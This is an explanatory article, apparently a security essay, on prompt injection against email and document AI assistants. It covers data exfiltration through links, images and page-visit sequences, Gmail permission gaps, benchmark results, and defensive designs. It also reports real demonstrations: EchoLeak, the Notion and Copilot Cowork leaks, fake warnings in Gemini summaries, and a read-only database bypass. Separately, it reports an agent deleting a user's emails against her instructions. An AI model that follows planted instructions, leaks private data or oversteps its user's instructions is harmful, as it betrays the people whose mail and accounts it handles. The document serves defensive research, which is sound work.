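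Allowing links only to well-known websites is an incomplete defence because, as OpenAI notes, many legitimate sites redirect visitors, so a link can start at a trusted address and end at the attacker's. OpenAI therefore checks the exact address against an index of public web pages, built by a crawler that has no access to anyone's conversations. If the address is in the index, the agent can open it automatically. Otherwise the agent must try something else, or the user sees a warning. An address containing the caterer's login code is very unlikely to be in the index, because nobody has published it.

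However, the *choice* of public addresses can also carry information. An attacker could publish 64 pages, wait for the crawler to find them, and have the assistant visit them in an order that spells out the code. Each visit would carry 6 bits, so four would be enough. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* proposes that an agent shouldn't visit the same address twice in a session, but accepts that this would still allow limited leakage. Without repeats, four visits could still be made in 64 × 63 × 62 × 61 different orders, or about 15 million, which is more than enough for a million codes. This attack is much more awkward than putting the code in a link, because the model would have to follow fairly elaborate instructions. OpenAI claims only to prevent quiet leaks through the address, and treats the check as one protection among several.

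### When reading changes something

Opening a link can damage integrity as well as confidentiality. By convention, an ordinary request for a web page only retrieves information, but the website's code determines what the request does. Links that confirm a booking or cancel a subscription can take effect as soon as someone opens them.

For example, suppose the caterer's wholesaler signs customers in by emailing them a single-use link instead of asking for a password. An attacker types the caterer's address into the wholesaler's sign-in page, and the link arrives in her inbox. The attacker then emails the assistant, asking it to open the link "to check that it still works". If the assistant does so, it uses up the link and signs its own browser in to her account. The attacker isn't signed in, but can now also try to extract what the assistant reads there. The assistant might also be able to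 cancel an order, if the wholesaler's site cancels orders in response to a simple page request.

Careful web developers require a further button press before opening a link does anything important. The assistant's developer can't count on this, because the attacker chooses the link and can pick a site without that safeguard. Read-only access restricts what the assistant can do to the mailbox, but it doesn't limit what a request does to somebody else's system.

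### "Ask before acting"

A developer can give the model a function that sends email and instruct it to ask before acting, but whether it asks still depends on the model. It receives the instruction as text, and the same input may include an attacker's claim that "the owner has already approved this message". Instructions can also fail without an attacker, as when OpenClaw deleted Summer Yue's emails against her instructions.

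Willison doubts that such instructions can be reliable, since attackers can phrase their requests in endlessly many ways. He is also suspicious of products that promise to catch 95% of attacks, which he calls a failing grade in web security. If each attempt had a 5% chance of success, and the attempts were independent, an attacker who sent 20 emails would succeed at least once with a probability of

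1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64.

Real attempts aren't independent, because an email that fails once will often fail again. But the attacker can change the wording after each failure, and sending another email takes almost no effort.

A limit enforced by permissions doesn't depend on how persuasive the email is. An approval step can also be an enforced limit, if ordinary code holds the message until the caterer clicks. It becomes a mere instruction if the model decides when to ask her. (Developers can enforce narrower limits on agents that keep the power to act, as CaMeL and related designs attempt to do.)

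Permissions are also a weak safeguard when they are broader than the task requires, as they often are, including in Gmail. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential, which lets a program into an account, doesn't establish which specific actions its holder is authorized to take.

### Does Gmail offer a draft-only permission?

It doesn't, as fnord77 complained on Hacker News. Each of the permissions that might suit a suggestion-only assistant has a drawback.

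| Gmail permission | What it allows | Drawback for the caterer |
|---|---|---|
| gmail.readonly | Viewing messages and settings | Suggestions must go somewhere else |
| gmail.metadata | Viewing labels and headers, but not the body | The assistant can't read the client's question |
| gmail.compose | Managing drafts and sending email | The assistant can send |
| gmail.insert | Adding emails to the mailbox | A hijacked assistant could plant a fake message |
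| gmail.modify | Reading, composing and sending email | The assistant can send, and can also move mail to the trash |

Google also has a permission for add-ons, small programs that run inside Gmail. It applies only while the user interacts with the add-on, but it also covers both drafts and sending. A more unusual option is to combine gmail.insert with gmail.readonly, which would let the assistant put its suggestions in the caterer's own inbox as messages without being able to email anyone else. However, the assistant could then also insert a message that appears to come from a supplier.

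Google's Gmail service for AI applications prevents them from sending mail by giving them no tool for it, although the permissions it requests allow sending. *Configure the Gmail MCP server* explains that the service connects applications to Gmail through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for giving models tools. Its nine tools search and read mail, create and list drafts, and manage labels. The setup instructions ask for gmail.readonly and gmail.compose. Google's *MCP Tools Reference* confirms that creating a draft requires gmail.compose or one of two broader permissions, all three of which also allow sending.

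Software with the resulting access token, the string of characters that proves its permission, could therefore bypass the nine tools and send a draft through Gmail directly. Smaller products have the same gap. A connector listed on Glama is described as draft-only, and its instructions tell users to supply a token with gmail.compose, "never gmail.send". That token still permits sending, even though the connector's own code may well be unable to do so.

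To close this gap, a developer can route the assistant's Gmail requests through a proxy, a program that inspects each request and either forwards or blocks it. The proxy must store the token where neither the model nor any code the model runs can read it, and must block every request that isn't on a short list of permitted ones. PolicyLayer, a company that sells such a proxy, gives a sample rule that allows draft creation up to 30 times a minute and denies every other tool.

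Google's *Method*, the reference page for sending an existing draft, gives an address that is the drafts address with "/send" added. A proxy that allowed every request beginning with the drafts address would therefore also allow requests to send drafts. Blocking only that sending address wouldn't be enough either, because Google provides a second address, intended for uploads, that does the same thing.

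Even a proxy that blocks both addresses should inspect the draft itself. A Gmail draft can have To, Cc and Bcc recipients, and its body can contain HTML, which can display images. The proxy could remove images and reject any recipient who wasn't already in the conversation, but PolicyLayer's sample rule does neither.

Microsoft's *Mail.ReadWrite.Shared* permission doesn't let a program send mail, but it does let it edit mail that has already arrived. An attacker might use this to change the bank details in a supplier's email, so that the caterer would find the false details when she checked the original. Microsoft's *Upcoming Breaking Changes to Modifying Sensitive Email Properties via Graph API* (2026) announces a partial remedy. From 31 December 2026, a program will need a higher permission, with an administrator's consent, to change the subject, body or recipients of a message that isn't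 a draft. The ordinary permission will still cover editing drafts.

### When the guarantee holds

The strongest promise a suggestion-only design can make is that no email can cause the software to disclose or change anything before the caterer acts. This holds under fairly strict conditions:

- The mail provider, or a proxy that the model can't get around, refuses every request except reading mail and saving suggestions.
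- The assistant can't search the web, open links or load images after it has read any private mail.
- The queue shows suggestions as plain text, without images, previews or working links.
- Every other program that receives the assistant's output, such as a calendar or task list, meets the same conditions.
- The caterer can trust the companies that run the software and the model, because they necessarily receive her mail.

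The third condition is mildly inconvenient, and the second makes the assistant somewhat less useful, but neither is unrealistic for a caterer who mainly wants help with replies. The setup described on Martin Fowler's website, with no internet connection and a plain text file for proposed replies, comes close to meeting all five conditions. Google's advice for Gmail is stricter in one respect. It tells users to avoid having the model process emails from unverified sources, which would rule out nearly every new enquiry the caterer receives.

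The guarantee from removing write access ends when the user acts on a suggestion. She might send a draft without noticing a blind-copied address, or act on a false note that a supplier has changed its bank account. Meta's rule isn't meant to protect against misinformation in an agent's answers, which Meta classes among the "lower consequence" results of prompt injection. That label seems too mild for an assistant whose advice can lead to a payment. Meta also accepts that its rule can fail if a user blindly confirms a warning.

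Careful reading doesn't prevent every leak, either. Suppose the attacker poses as a client and asks for a quote, hiding instructions in the request. They tell the model to open its draft with "Hello" if the caterer's mailbox contains a message from a certain rival, and with "Hi" if it doesn't. She reads the draft, sees nothing wrong and sends it, and the attacker learns one bit about her private mail. Twenty such choices would be enough to convey a login code, though a model might not carry out the scheme accurately.

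The caterer's reply is like the bill in Lampson's paper, a message that the other party is supposed to receive. Lampson's remedy was to let the customer, rather than the service, determine what goes into such a channel. The caterer could do this by writing the reply herself from the facts the assistant found. If she picked from four standard replies on the assistant's advice, each reply could still carry up to two bits of information from the assistant.

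## Tests of models that read untrusted text

A stranger's email can change what an AI assistant writes even if the assistant can't send anything. Researchers have measured how often planted text steers a model, but mostly by counting harmful actions rather than bad advice. A low attack success rate may therefore mean that the planted text didn't influence the model, or only that the model lacked the tools to do what the attacker wanted.

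### What AgentDojo counts as a successful attack

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark that researchers were still using in 2026. It simulates office work (email, calendar and files), the chat service Slack, travel booking and online banking.

Each test has two parts. The user task is what the user asks for, such as the number of appointments she has today. The injection task is what the attacker wants, such as having a security code sent to his own address, and the benchmark plants it in something the agent will read. Debenedetti and colleagues paired every user task with every injection task in the same setting. For office work, Slack, travel and banking, in that order, this gives

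(40 × 6) + (21 × 5) + (20 × 7) + (16 × 9) = 629 tests.

They report three scores:

- Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody attacks it.
- Utility under attack is the share of tests in which it completes the user's task without harmful side effects.
- The targeted attack success rate is the share of tests in which the attacker gets what he wanted.

Ordinary code scores these tests, because an attack that fools the agent might also fool a model acting as judge. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) gives the examples of checking whether an email was sent or money was transferred. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) ran AgentDojo on 13 models and judged attacks by the final state of the simulated accounts and the record of tool calls.

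If the caterer's assistant took this test with only the tools for reading, its attack success rate on goals like sending the security code would be 0%, however many planted instructions the model tried to follow. The rate would still be 0% if the planted text caused the model to report two appointments instead of three, since that wasn't the attacker's goal.

Utility under attack would reflect some of these errors, because the check for a question about appointments tests the answer. But the score also falls when the model makes an ordinary mistake, or when it answers correctly but also sends the code, so it doesn't measure how often planted text corrupts advice.

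AgentDojo provides good evidence for taking away a model's power to act. In one defence, the "tool filter", OpenAI's GPT-4o chose the tools it needed before reading any untrusted data and lost access to the rest. This cut the attack success rate to 7.5%, largely because many user tasks only required reading, while the attacker needed to send or change something. float4's proposal makes a similar restriction permanent.

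The filter can't block an attack that needs the same tools as the user's task, which was the case in 17% of the tests. Debenedetti and colleagues also describe an attack that would get past stricter forms of isolation because it needs no tool calls beyond those the user wanted. In their example, a user asks for a hotel recommendation, and text in one hotel's listing makes the model always choose that hotel.

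### Attackers who adapt

A defence that does well on a fixed set of attacks can still fail against new ones. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who kept revising their text in response to the results. Ten of the defences were mainly meant to stop prompt injection, and the other two were meant to stop users from getting harmful content out of a model. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

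Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching are meant to keep the model's attention on the user's request. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, but an automated search for better wording raised this to over 95%. Against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist planted instructions, the success rate rose from 2% to 96%. Of the four detectors tested, which screen text for attacks, PIGuard was the most resistant, but attacks still succeeded against it 71% of the time.

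More than 500 people took part in a related competition. On a selected subset of the tests, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human attackers collectively succeeded every time. Only one participant had to succeed for the group to be counted as successful, so the result doesn't mean each person could break every defence.

Two of the tests measured the model's text instead of its actions, so they apply more directly to an assistant that only makes suggestions. In the test of a defence called StruQ, the attacker tried to make the model print a set phrase instead of its answer, and succeeded in every case. In the test of another defence, Data Sentinel, the attacker tried to switch the model from one sorting task to another, such as from judging a message's tone to judging whether it was spam. The model did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as a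 model with no defence. An inbox assistant that sorts enquiries does similar work, and an attacker could make it misfile them even if it had no permission to send anything.

Nasr and colleagues made the tests demanding by allowing the attackers plenty of computing power and giving the automated search each detector's confidence score. A stranger who writes to the caterer doesn't see those scores, though he could subscribe to the same assistant and practise attacks on his own inbox.

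### Injection rates in system cards

AI companies publish attack success rates for their own models in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. The rates for GPT-6 Astra are in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). For Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, the figures below are from Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* covers Opus 4.8, and another VentureBeat article covers Opus 4.6. Gray Swan, named in three rows, is a company that tests AI systems by attacking them.

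| Model | Test | Conditions | Attack success | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's own planted-text attacks | Average per query | 0.21% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan: coding, tool use and computer use | Within 15 attempts, safeguards on | 8.5% | OpenAI |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan | One attempt | 0.2% | Schneier on Security |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan | Within 15 attempts | 2.0% | Schneier on Security |
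| Claude Opus 5 | Web browsing | 129 scenarios | 0% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Web browsing | Per attempt, safeguards off | 31.5% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Web browsing | Per attempt, safeguards on | 0.5% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | One attempt, safeguards off | 17.8% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | Within 200 attempts, safeguards off | 78.6% | VentureBeat |

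The attack success rate depends at least as much on the conditions as on the model. Safeguards cut the rate for Opus 4.8 from 31.5% to 0.5%, so the lower figure doesn't apply to developers who use the model without them. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but in a graphical interface the attacker eventually succeeded 78.6% of the time, or 57.1% with safeguards on.

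The attempts on Opus 4.6 were far from independent. If each had independently had a 17.8% chance of success, eight attempts would have given the attacker about a 79% chance of succeeding at least once. The attacker needed 200 attempts to reach that rate, probably because some scenarios were much harder to attack than others.

The table's rates for Opus 5 (2.0%) and Astra (8.5%) aren't safe to compare. They come from different sources, and the attacks or settings evidently differed, because the sources also give different rates for a third model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Its rate within 15 attempts on a Gray Swan benchmark was 20.0% in the figures quoted by Schneier on Security and 27.0% in OpenAI's.

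OpenAI's internal rate of 0.21% also calls for caution because the company generates the test attacks with GPT-Red, an automated attacker, and used GPT-Red's approach to train Astra to resist them. The 1,810 Gray Swan attacks came from competitions held earlier in 2026, before Astra's release, so nobody had adapted them to Astra's weaknesses. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* adds that rates like these measure attempts in test environments, not the probability of a real breach.

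Still, the newer models seem to resist planted text better. The Gray Swan rate within 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5, and from 27.0% for Sol to 8.5% for Astra. OpenAI also gave both its models access to a simulated message board full of improper instructions, which Sol followed in 52% of samples and Astra in none.

The harms in OpenAI's Gray Swan tests were data theft, data destruction, system compromise and unauthorised payments. An assistant that could only read mail and show plain-text suggestions couldn't carry out any of them, even with the weakest model in the table. Its score would reflect its permissions, so the caterer couldn't use it to judge whether to trust a draft.

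### When the attack changes only the advice

*The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) calls the attacks that these scores tend to miss "content-only manipulation". The model takes the same steps it would have taken anyway, but the attacker changes what it writes or the details it passes to a tool. In the paper's example, a user asks for a summary of a $500 invoice, and planted text makes the model report $50.

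To test such attacks, they paired each of AgentDojo's 40 office tasks with one of the benchmark's own attacks. GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheaper relative of Sol, completed every task and resisted every attack. The researchers then had another model rewrite the attacks so that they concerned the same subject as the user's task, took effect only under a stated condition, and changed content without adding steps. With no extra defence, the rewritten attacks succeeded in 7 of the 40 cases (17.5%).

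With so few cases, the underlying rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 32%. The rewriting also changed three properties at once, so it is unclear from the experiment how much of the increase came from targeting content. Some attacks may have altered a detail of an action, such as a meeting's date, rather than the answer shown to the user. This distinction matters little for a suggestion-only assistant, because an altered detail would become an altered suggestion.

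The result is nonetheless the best recent evidence that a model can score perfectly on attacks that call for actions and still give corrupted output. Two defences reduced the rate to 3 cases in 40. With PromptArmor, which uses a language model to remove planted instructions before the agent reads the text, the agent still completed 90% of the user tasks. With the other, a small detector, it completed only 40%. MELON, which Nasr and colleagues had also broken, did no better than no defence.

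Some newer benchmarks test for this kind of harm directly. The attack goals in *PIArena* (2026) include adding phishing links to an answer, promoting a product, and falsely telling the user that a subscription has expired or a server has failed. None of these requires the model to use a tool.

Experiments on recommendations are the closest match to the inbox assistant, since their output is also a suggestion. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) tested a shopping assistant built around Google's protocol for payments by AI agents. Without an attack, the assistant ranked products sensibly. When the researchers planted text in one product's description, that product came first in all ten trials, and in six of them the ranking clearly contradicted what the user had asked for. The digital signatures on the resulting payment authorisations remained valid, but the protocol's security only confirmed what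 had been authorised and did not check whether the advice was good.

Ten trials of one system can show that the attack is possible, but not how often it would succeed on other systems. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of attempts to influence AI search, considers a 2025 study by Nestaas and colleagues the strongest published demonstration across several commercial systems. In one of the study's tests, planted text raised the recommendation rate of a fictitious camera from 34.0% to 59.4%. The survey cautions that the researchers controlled the web pages and that the commercial systems have changed since. It also criticises a 2026 experiment that gave the model a fixed list of ten products. That design can show whether planted text moves a product up the list, but not whether a search would have found the product.

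Planted text can also make an assistant less likely to recommend a product. In *The Injection Paradox* (2026), researchers asked seven OpenAI and Anthropic models, in Korean, to recommend wireless earbuds from 40 documents, and planted text suppressed a brand. If the caterer asked her assistant to shortlist suppliers, an attacker might try to get a rival left out. She would be less likely to notice a missing supplier than an odd choice at the top of the list.

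### Designs that limit what planted text can do

A developer can design the software to limit what a successful attack can do, instead of training the model to recognise attacks. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees. They propose six designs that restrict agents more tightly, based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a consequential action. The table applies these designs to the caterer's inbox.

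| Design | How the assistant would work | What a planted email could still change |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model turns her request into one of a few preset actions and never sees the results | Nothing, because the model doesn't read the email |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading any mail | The details of those calls, such as a message's text or recipient |
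| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each email and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | The answer about that email |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, while another reads the mail and has no tools | Whatever the second model writes |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program with fixed steps, and the software runs it on the mail | The content that passes through those steps |
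| Context minimisation | The software removes her request before the model writes its answer | The answer, if the model still reads the email |

Context minimisation mainly addresses a different problem, in which the user's own request contains planted text, perhaps because she pasted it from a website.

Most of these designs protect the assistant's actions better than its advice. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that, in their example of an email assistant, an attacker could tamper with a drafted reply even under the dual LLM design. They would also ask the user to confirm consequential actions, but warn that even a vigilant user might miss data hidden in a draft.

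Map-reduce protects advice better, at least when the advice is a ranking. If a separate model scored each job applicant from 1 to 5, an applicant who planted text in his application could raise his own score but couldn't lower anyone else's. This works by restricting what the model can output, as with the low-bandwidth oracle, which can only answer from a list, so it is no use for writing replies.

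CaMeL, published by Google DeepMind in 2025, is a code-then-execute design. Suppose the caterer has an assistant that *can* send email, and asks it to send Friday's delivery times to her driver:

1. A planning model reads her request, but none of her mail, and writes a short program. The program will find Friday's orders, extract the delivery times and email them to the driver.
2. Ordinary software starts the program and fetches the orders.
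3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the orders and extracts the times.
4. Before sending the message, the software checks it against security policies. For example, a policy might allow order details to go only to her staff.
5. If the check succeeds, the software sends the message.

An instruction planted in one of the orders can't add a step to the program, because the planning model finishes writing the program before the second model reads the order. But the instruction could make the second model write 4 p.m. instead of 2 p.m., and the message would then go to the right driver with the wrong time. CaMeL therefore doesn't guarantee the accuracy of the text that a user sees, a limit that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge.

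CaMeL had the lowest attack success rate in Chang and colleagues' experiment, with 1 of the 40 rewritten attacks succeeding. However, the assistant completed only 11 of the 40 user tasks with CaMeL, compared with 36 with PromptArmor. Some of CaMeL's apparent protection may come from failing to finish tasks, since an attack can't corrupt an answer that the assistant never produces. These figures are for one inexpensive model under attack, and CaMeL may reduce task completion less in other conditions.

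CaMeL would add little to the one-call assistant, because the developer has already fixed the steps and the model has no tools to misuse. Planted text could still change the draft, and CaMeL doesn't rule that out.

The searching assistant could benefit more from the design but is harder to fit into it. It looks up the March quote because a client's email mentions it, so a planner that hasn't read the email can't specify the search. The program could let the second model choose the search terms. An attacker could then influence which of the caterer's private messages went into the draft, but still couldn't add a step that sent them anywhere.

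A developer can protect particular facts by having the software insert them instead of the model. The software could copy the current price from the caterer's price list into the draft after the model had written the rest. A client's email couldn't change that figure, but it could still affect the sentence around it, or whether the draft mentioned a price at all.

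## Reported cases in which reading or suggesting was enough

In a real product, planted text can do harm through the page that displays the answer, the approval prompt or the person who reads both. A benchmark that tests a model in a simulated inbox doesn't include these. Most of the cases below are demonstrations by security researchers, not attacks on real users. The exceptions are marketing tricks that Microsoft found in email traffic and a case in which an agent emptied an inbox with no attacker involved.

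### Answers that carried data out

In June 2025, the security researchers at Aim Labs published a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that they called EchoLeak. Copilot answers an employee's questions by searching what she can open at work, including her mailbox, stored files and Teams chats. The attack didn't need Copilot to send, change or delete anything. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, describes how it worked:

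1. The attacker emails the employee instructions that seem to be meant for her and never mention AI, which gets them past Microsoft's filter for planted text.
2. She later asks Copilot about something at work, and Copilot retrieves the attacker's email along with genuine documents. To make this more likely, the researchers divided one long email into sections on common subjects, such as staff leave.
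3. The model picks out the most sensitive information it has retrieved and writes an answer containing an image, with that information in the image's address.
4. Her browser loads the image, which delivers the information to the attacker.

The researchers called the attack "zero-click" because the employee didn't approve anything or click on a link, though she had to ask Copilot a question. The planted text also included an instruction not to mention the email, so she would have had little reason to suspect it.

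Microsoft had tried to block this route by making Copilot remove links and images that pointed outside the company, and by letting its web page load images only from approved addresses. But the researchers found a way of writing links that Copilot didn't recognise. They also found that one approved address, which belonged to Teams, would fetch any other address on request, so the data left through Microsoft's own service.

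Aim Labs told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft finished its patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in a Spanish government database of security flaws, rates the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that Microsoft said nobody had exploited the flaw and customers didn't need to do anything. Ravia thinks that before the patch, customers couldn't have protected themselves by changing a setting.

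A year later, Microsoft disclosed another flaw that let an outsider obtain information from Copilot. Microsoft's *CVE-2026-42824* describes it in almost the same words as EchoLeak and says the company had already dealt with the new flaw. The two flaws may have worked differently, but the patch for EchoLeak evidently didn't end this kind of problem.

Superhuman, an email program with an AI assistant, is an even closer match to the caterer's assistant. Willison's *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”* describes a January 2026 demonstration in which a user asked the assistant to summarise recent mail. Text planted in one email made it take content from dozens of others, some of it financial, legal or medical, and submit it to the attacker's Google Form. The attack worked because Superhuman allowed images from Google's documents site, where a Google Form can record data from an ordinary page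 request. Superhuman treated the report as urgent and fixed the flaw.

Salesforce's assistant for sales teams had a related weakness in 2025. Its list of approved image sources included a web domain whose registration had expired. Researchers at Noma Security registered the domain and received customers' details there. Salesforce corrected the list and stopped the assistant from producing links to untrusted sites.

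All three companies had a list of trusted addresses, and in each case something on the list could pass data to a stranger. Such a list is hard to keep safe because its owner has to know everything each approved site can do and notice when a site changes hands. A suggestion queue that shows only plain text doesn't need a list.

### An approval box that came too late

Notion AI, an assistant built into the document program Notion, did ask its user for approval. PromptArmor's *Notion AI* describes a demonstration from January 2026 in which a user uploads a job applicant's CV and asks for help updating a hiring tracker. (PromptArmor is a security company that shares its name with one of the defences in the previous section.) The CV contains instructions in tiny white letters that lead the model to put the tracker's text into the address of an image and add that image to the page.

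Notion asked the user whether she trusted the outside site only after it had saved the edit and her browser had requested the image. The attacker could therefore read the salary expectations and the comments on candidates whether she answered yes or no.

A developer could make the same mistake with an assistant that can only suggest edits. If the software loads images when it displays a proposed edit, the data is sent out while the user is still deciding whether to accept the edit.

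PromptArmor found this problem in Notion's email assistant too. Its drafts could load outside images, and so could leak data before anyone sent them. The risk was smaller there because the assistant seemed to read only the Notion pages that the user named in her request. But if she named both a confidential page and one with planted text, the draft could leak details of the confidential page to the attacker. Of the cases here, this one probably counts most strongly against float4's view that drafts for review would bring "0% of the risk".

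PromptArmor reported the flaw on 24 December 2025 through HackerOne, which handles such reports for companies. HackerOne's staff closed the report five days later as not applicable, apparently before Notion had seen it. After PromptArmor published its findings on 7 January, Notion confirmed the problem and corrected how it saved document edits that night. In its demonstration, PromptArmor didn't concentrate on getting past Notion's scan of uploaded files for planted instructions, and argued that an attacker could put the instructions on a web page instead.

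### Messages to oneself

Copilot Cowork is a Microsoft product that works with all of its user's permissions. According to Microsoft's documentation, it would ask before sending an email or posting in Teams. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, which Willison linked to on 26 May 2026, found that when a message was addressed to the user herself, Cowork sent it without asking, and she couldn't change this in the settings.

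The exception allowed data to leak because a note to oneself could contain images from outside sites. It presumably seemed harmless, since such a note doesn't reach anyone else. In the demonstration, the user asked Cowork to review her week, and planted text made it send her a Teams message with data hidden in the image addresses. When she opened the message, the data went to the attacker.

The data consisted of download links that work for anyone who has them, without a password. Limiting how much a channel can carry is therefore a less reliable way to keep a leak tolerable, because a link is at most a few hundred characters long but can open a file of any size. Under a limit of a few hundred characters, copying out the caterer's accounts would be very difficult, but an attacker could still steal a link to them.

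The attack worked in all five of PromptArmor's trials. Five trials are few, and an attack with a true success rate of 55% would still succeed five times out of five about 5% of the time:

0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05

Cowork also had more reason to treat the planted text as guidance than it would a stranger's email, because the text was in a "skill", a file of instructions that the user had found online and uploaded. PromptArmor says that the attack doesn't depend on where the text comes from, but its five trials don't show how often an email would work. With a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.7, Cowork searched more thoroughly for recent documents and leaked more of them.

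PromptArmor presented this as a risk of the product's design rather than a single bug. It advised administrators to restrict what Cowork could access or to block downloads of sensitive files, though blocking downloads also stops people from opening those files in programs like Word.

A developer could easily build a suggestion-only assistant with this weakness. Gmail has no draft-only permission, so the developer might email the caterer her suggestions instead of saving them as drafts. The safety of this approach would depend on how her mail program displayed them.

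### A name spelt out in page visits

Reading web pages can be enough to leak data even if the assistant can't write its own web addresses. Anthropic gave Claude a tool that opened pages only at addresses the user had typed or a search had found, so Claude couldn't add a private detail to the end of an attacker's address. Willison admired the design, but in July 2026 he reported that Ayush Paul had found a flaw in it.

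Claude could also follow links on a page it had already opened. Paul built a website that supposedly needed the user's name and had a link for each letter of the alphabet. Each link led to a page with links for the next letter. Claude knew the user's name from earlier conversations and spelt it out by following links, which Paul's server recorded. Paul obtained the user's name, home city and employer this way. The protection was a fixed rule about addresses, and no person approved each visit.

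This is a practical version of the leak through a choice of public pages. With 26 links on each page, every visit carries

log₂ 26 ≈ 4.7 bits,

and eight visits spell an eight-letter name. Anthropic said that it had already found the problem itself, and it removed Claude's ability to follow links from pages opened with the tool. That closed this route, though a page that Claude finds through a search can still contain planted text.

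### Summaries and recommendations that misled

In the leaks above, the software could in principle have blocked the outgoing data. Blocking wouldn't prevent harm that lies in what the user believes, because that harm can occur without any data leaving.

*Phishing For Gemini* (Figueroa, 2025) describes a flaw in Gmail's email summary button. An attacker hides an instruction in an email, for example in white text. When the recipient asks for a summary, Gemini, Google's assistant, ends it with a warning that her password has been stolen and a number to call. The warning seems to come from Google, and checking the original email wouldn't reveal the trick because she can't see the instruction there.

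Gemini only had to read one email and summarize it. An approval step could not have helped, because there was no action to approve. The harm would come later, if the recipient called the number in the summary and gave her password to whoever answered.

This too was a demonstration, which a researcher had submitted to 0DIN, a Mozilla programme that rewards people for finding flaws in AI products. According to TechRepublic's *Hackers Can Hide Malicious Code in Gemini’s Email Summaries*, neither Google, the researcher nor 0DIN knew of a verified case involving real users.

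Google described its defences against planted text in June 2025, the month before Figueroa's post. Dataconomy reports that after the post, Google told reporters it was still introducing some of them. Android Authority's *Beware! Research shows Gmail's AI email summaries can be hacked* (2025) reports that Google trains its models to ignore malicious instructions, removes suspicious links from summaries and has Gemini ask for confirmation before actions such as deleting a task. Only the training clearly applies here, since the fake warning contained a phone number instead of a link and Gemini only had to include it in the summary.

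Figueroa recommended that companies remove invisible text before the model reads a message, and check summaries for phone numbers and urgent warnings. Both measures would make this attack harder, but they wouldn't stop an attacker who used visible text near the bottom of a long email to make the summary give a caterer the wrong delivery date.

There is better evidence of real attempts to influence what assistants recommend. Microsoft (2026) found companies using "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites to promote themselves. Each button opens the visitor's assistant with a prompt already filled in, containing both a request to summarize the page and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant saves that instruction, it may favour the company weeks later, when the visitor has forgotten the button.

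Microsoft reviewed AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different requests of this kind from 31 companies. The companies were real businesses in fields such as health, finance and law, and one sold security products. Free software for adding these buttons to a website was already available, and its makers advertised it as a way to "build presence in AI memory".

These were real attempts, but Microsoft counted only the requests, not how many assistants saved them or how many customers bought something as a result. It says the effect varied between assistants and over time. In several cases, it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier in Copilot. Microsoft's protections include filters for planted instructions, and users can view and delete what Copilot has remembered.

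The visitor approves something by clicking the button, but she thinks she is asking for a summary. When developers list what an assistant can change, they can easily overlook its memory. Suppose the caterer's assistant can't send email or edit her mailbox, but keeps notes about her preferences. If a supplier's newsletter can add "prefers our linen" to those notes, that change will affect the suggestions she gets for months. A developer can prevent this by letting only the caterer add to the notes.

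Microsoft also suggests asking the assistant to explain a suspicious recommendation. This might help if the explanation mentions the saved note. But a model's stated reasons may not be the real ones, so looking through the saved notes is a better check.

### Read-only limits that someone could get around

The cases so far mostly left the read-only limit intact and went around it. Researchers have also broken such limits directly.

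One connector that lets a model query a PostgreSQL database was supposed to allow only reading. It ran the model's query inside a read-only transaction, but the query could contain several commands, and one of them could end the transaction. Any commands after that could change the data, because the connector's account had permission to write.

TrendAI's *Pwning Agentic AI Part II* tested an AI agent on a simulated support desk, where it read customers' tickets from the database and answered them in comments that the customers could see. The researchers submitted a ticket that looked like a note about internal procedure, and the agent followed it. In two queries that nobody approved, the agent read a table of authentication tokens, session tokens and API keys, got around the read-only limit, and posted them all in the comments. Anyone who holds these tokens and keys can use the accounts or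 services they belong to.

Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) had already described the flaw in August 2025. Anthropic, which wrote the original connector, had stopped supporting it that July, but people were still downloading one version about 21,000 times a week. Docker, a company that distributes packaged software, offered another version until early 2026. TrendAI reported the flaw on 28 January, and Docker confirmed it two days later and then removed the package. Anyone who had already installed the package would still have had to replace it.

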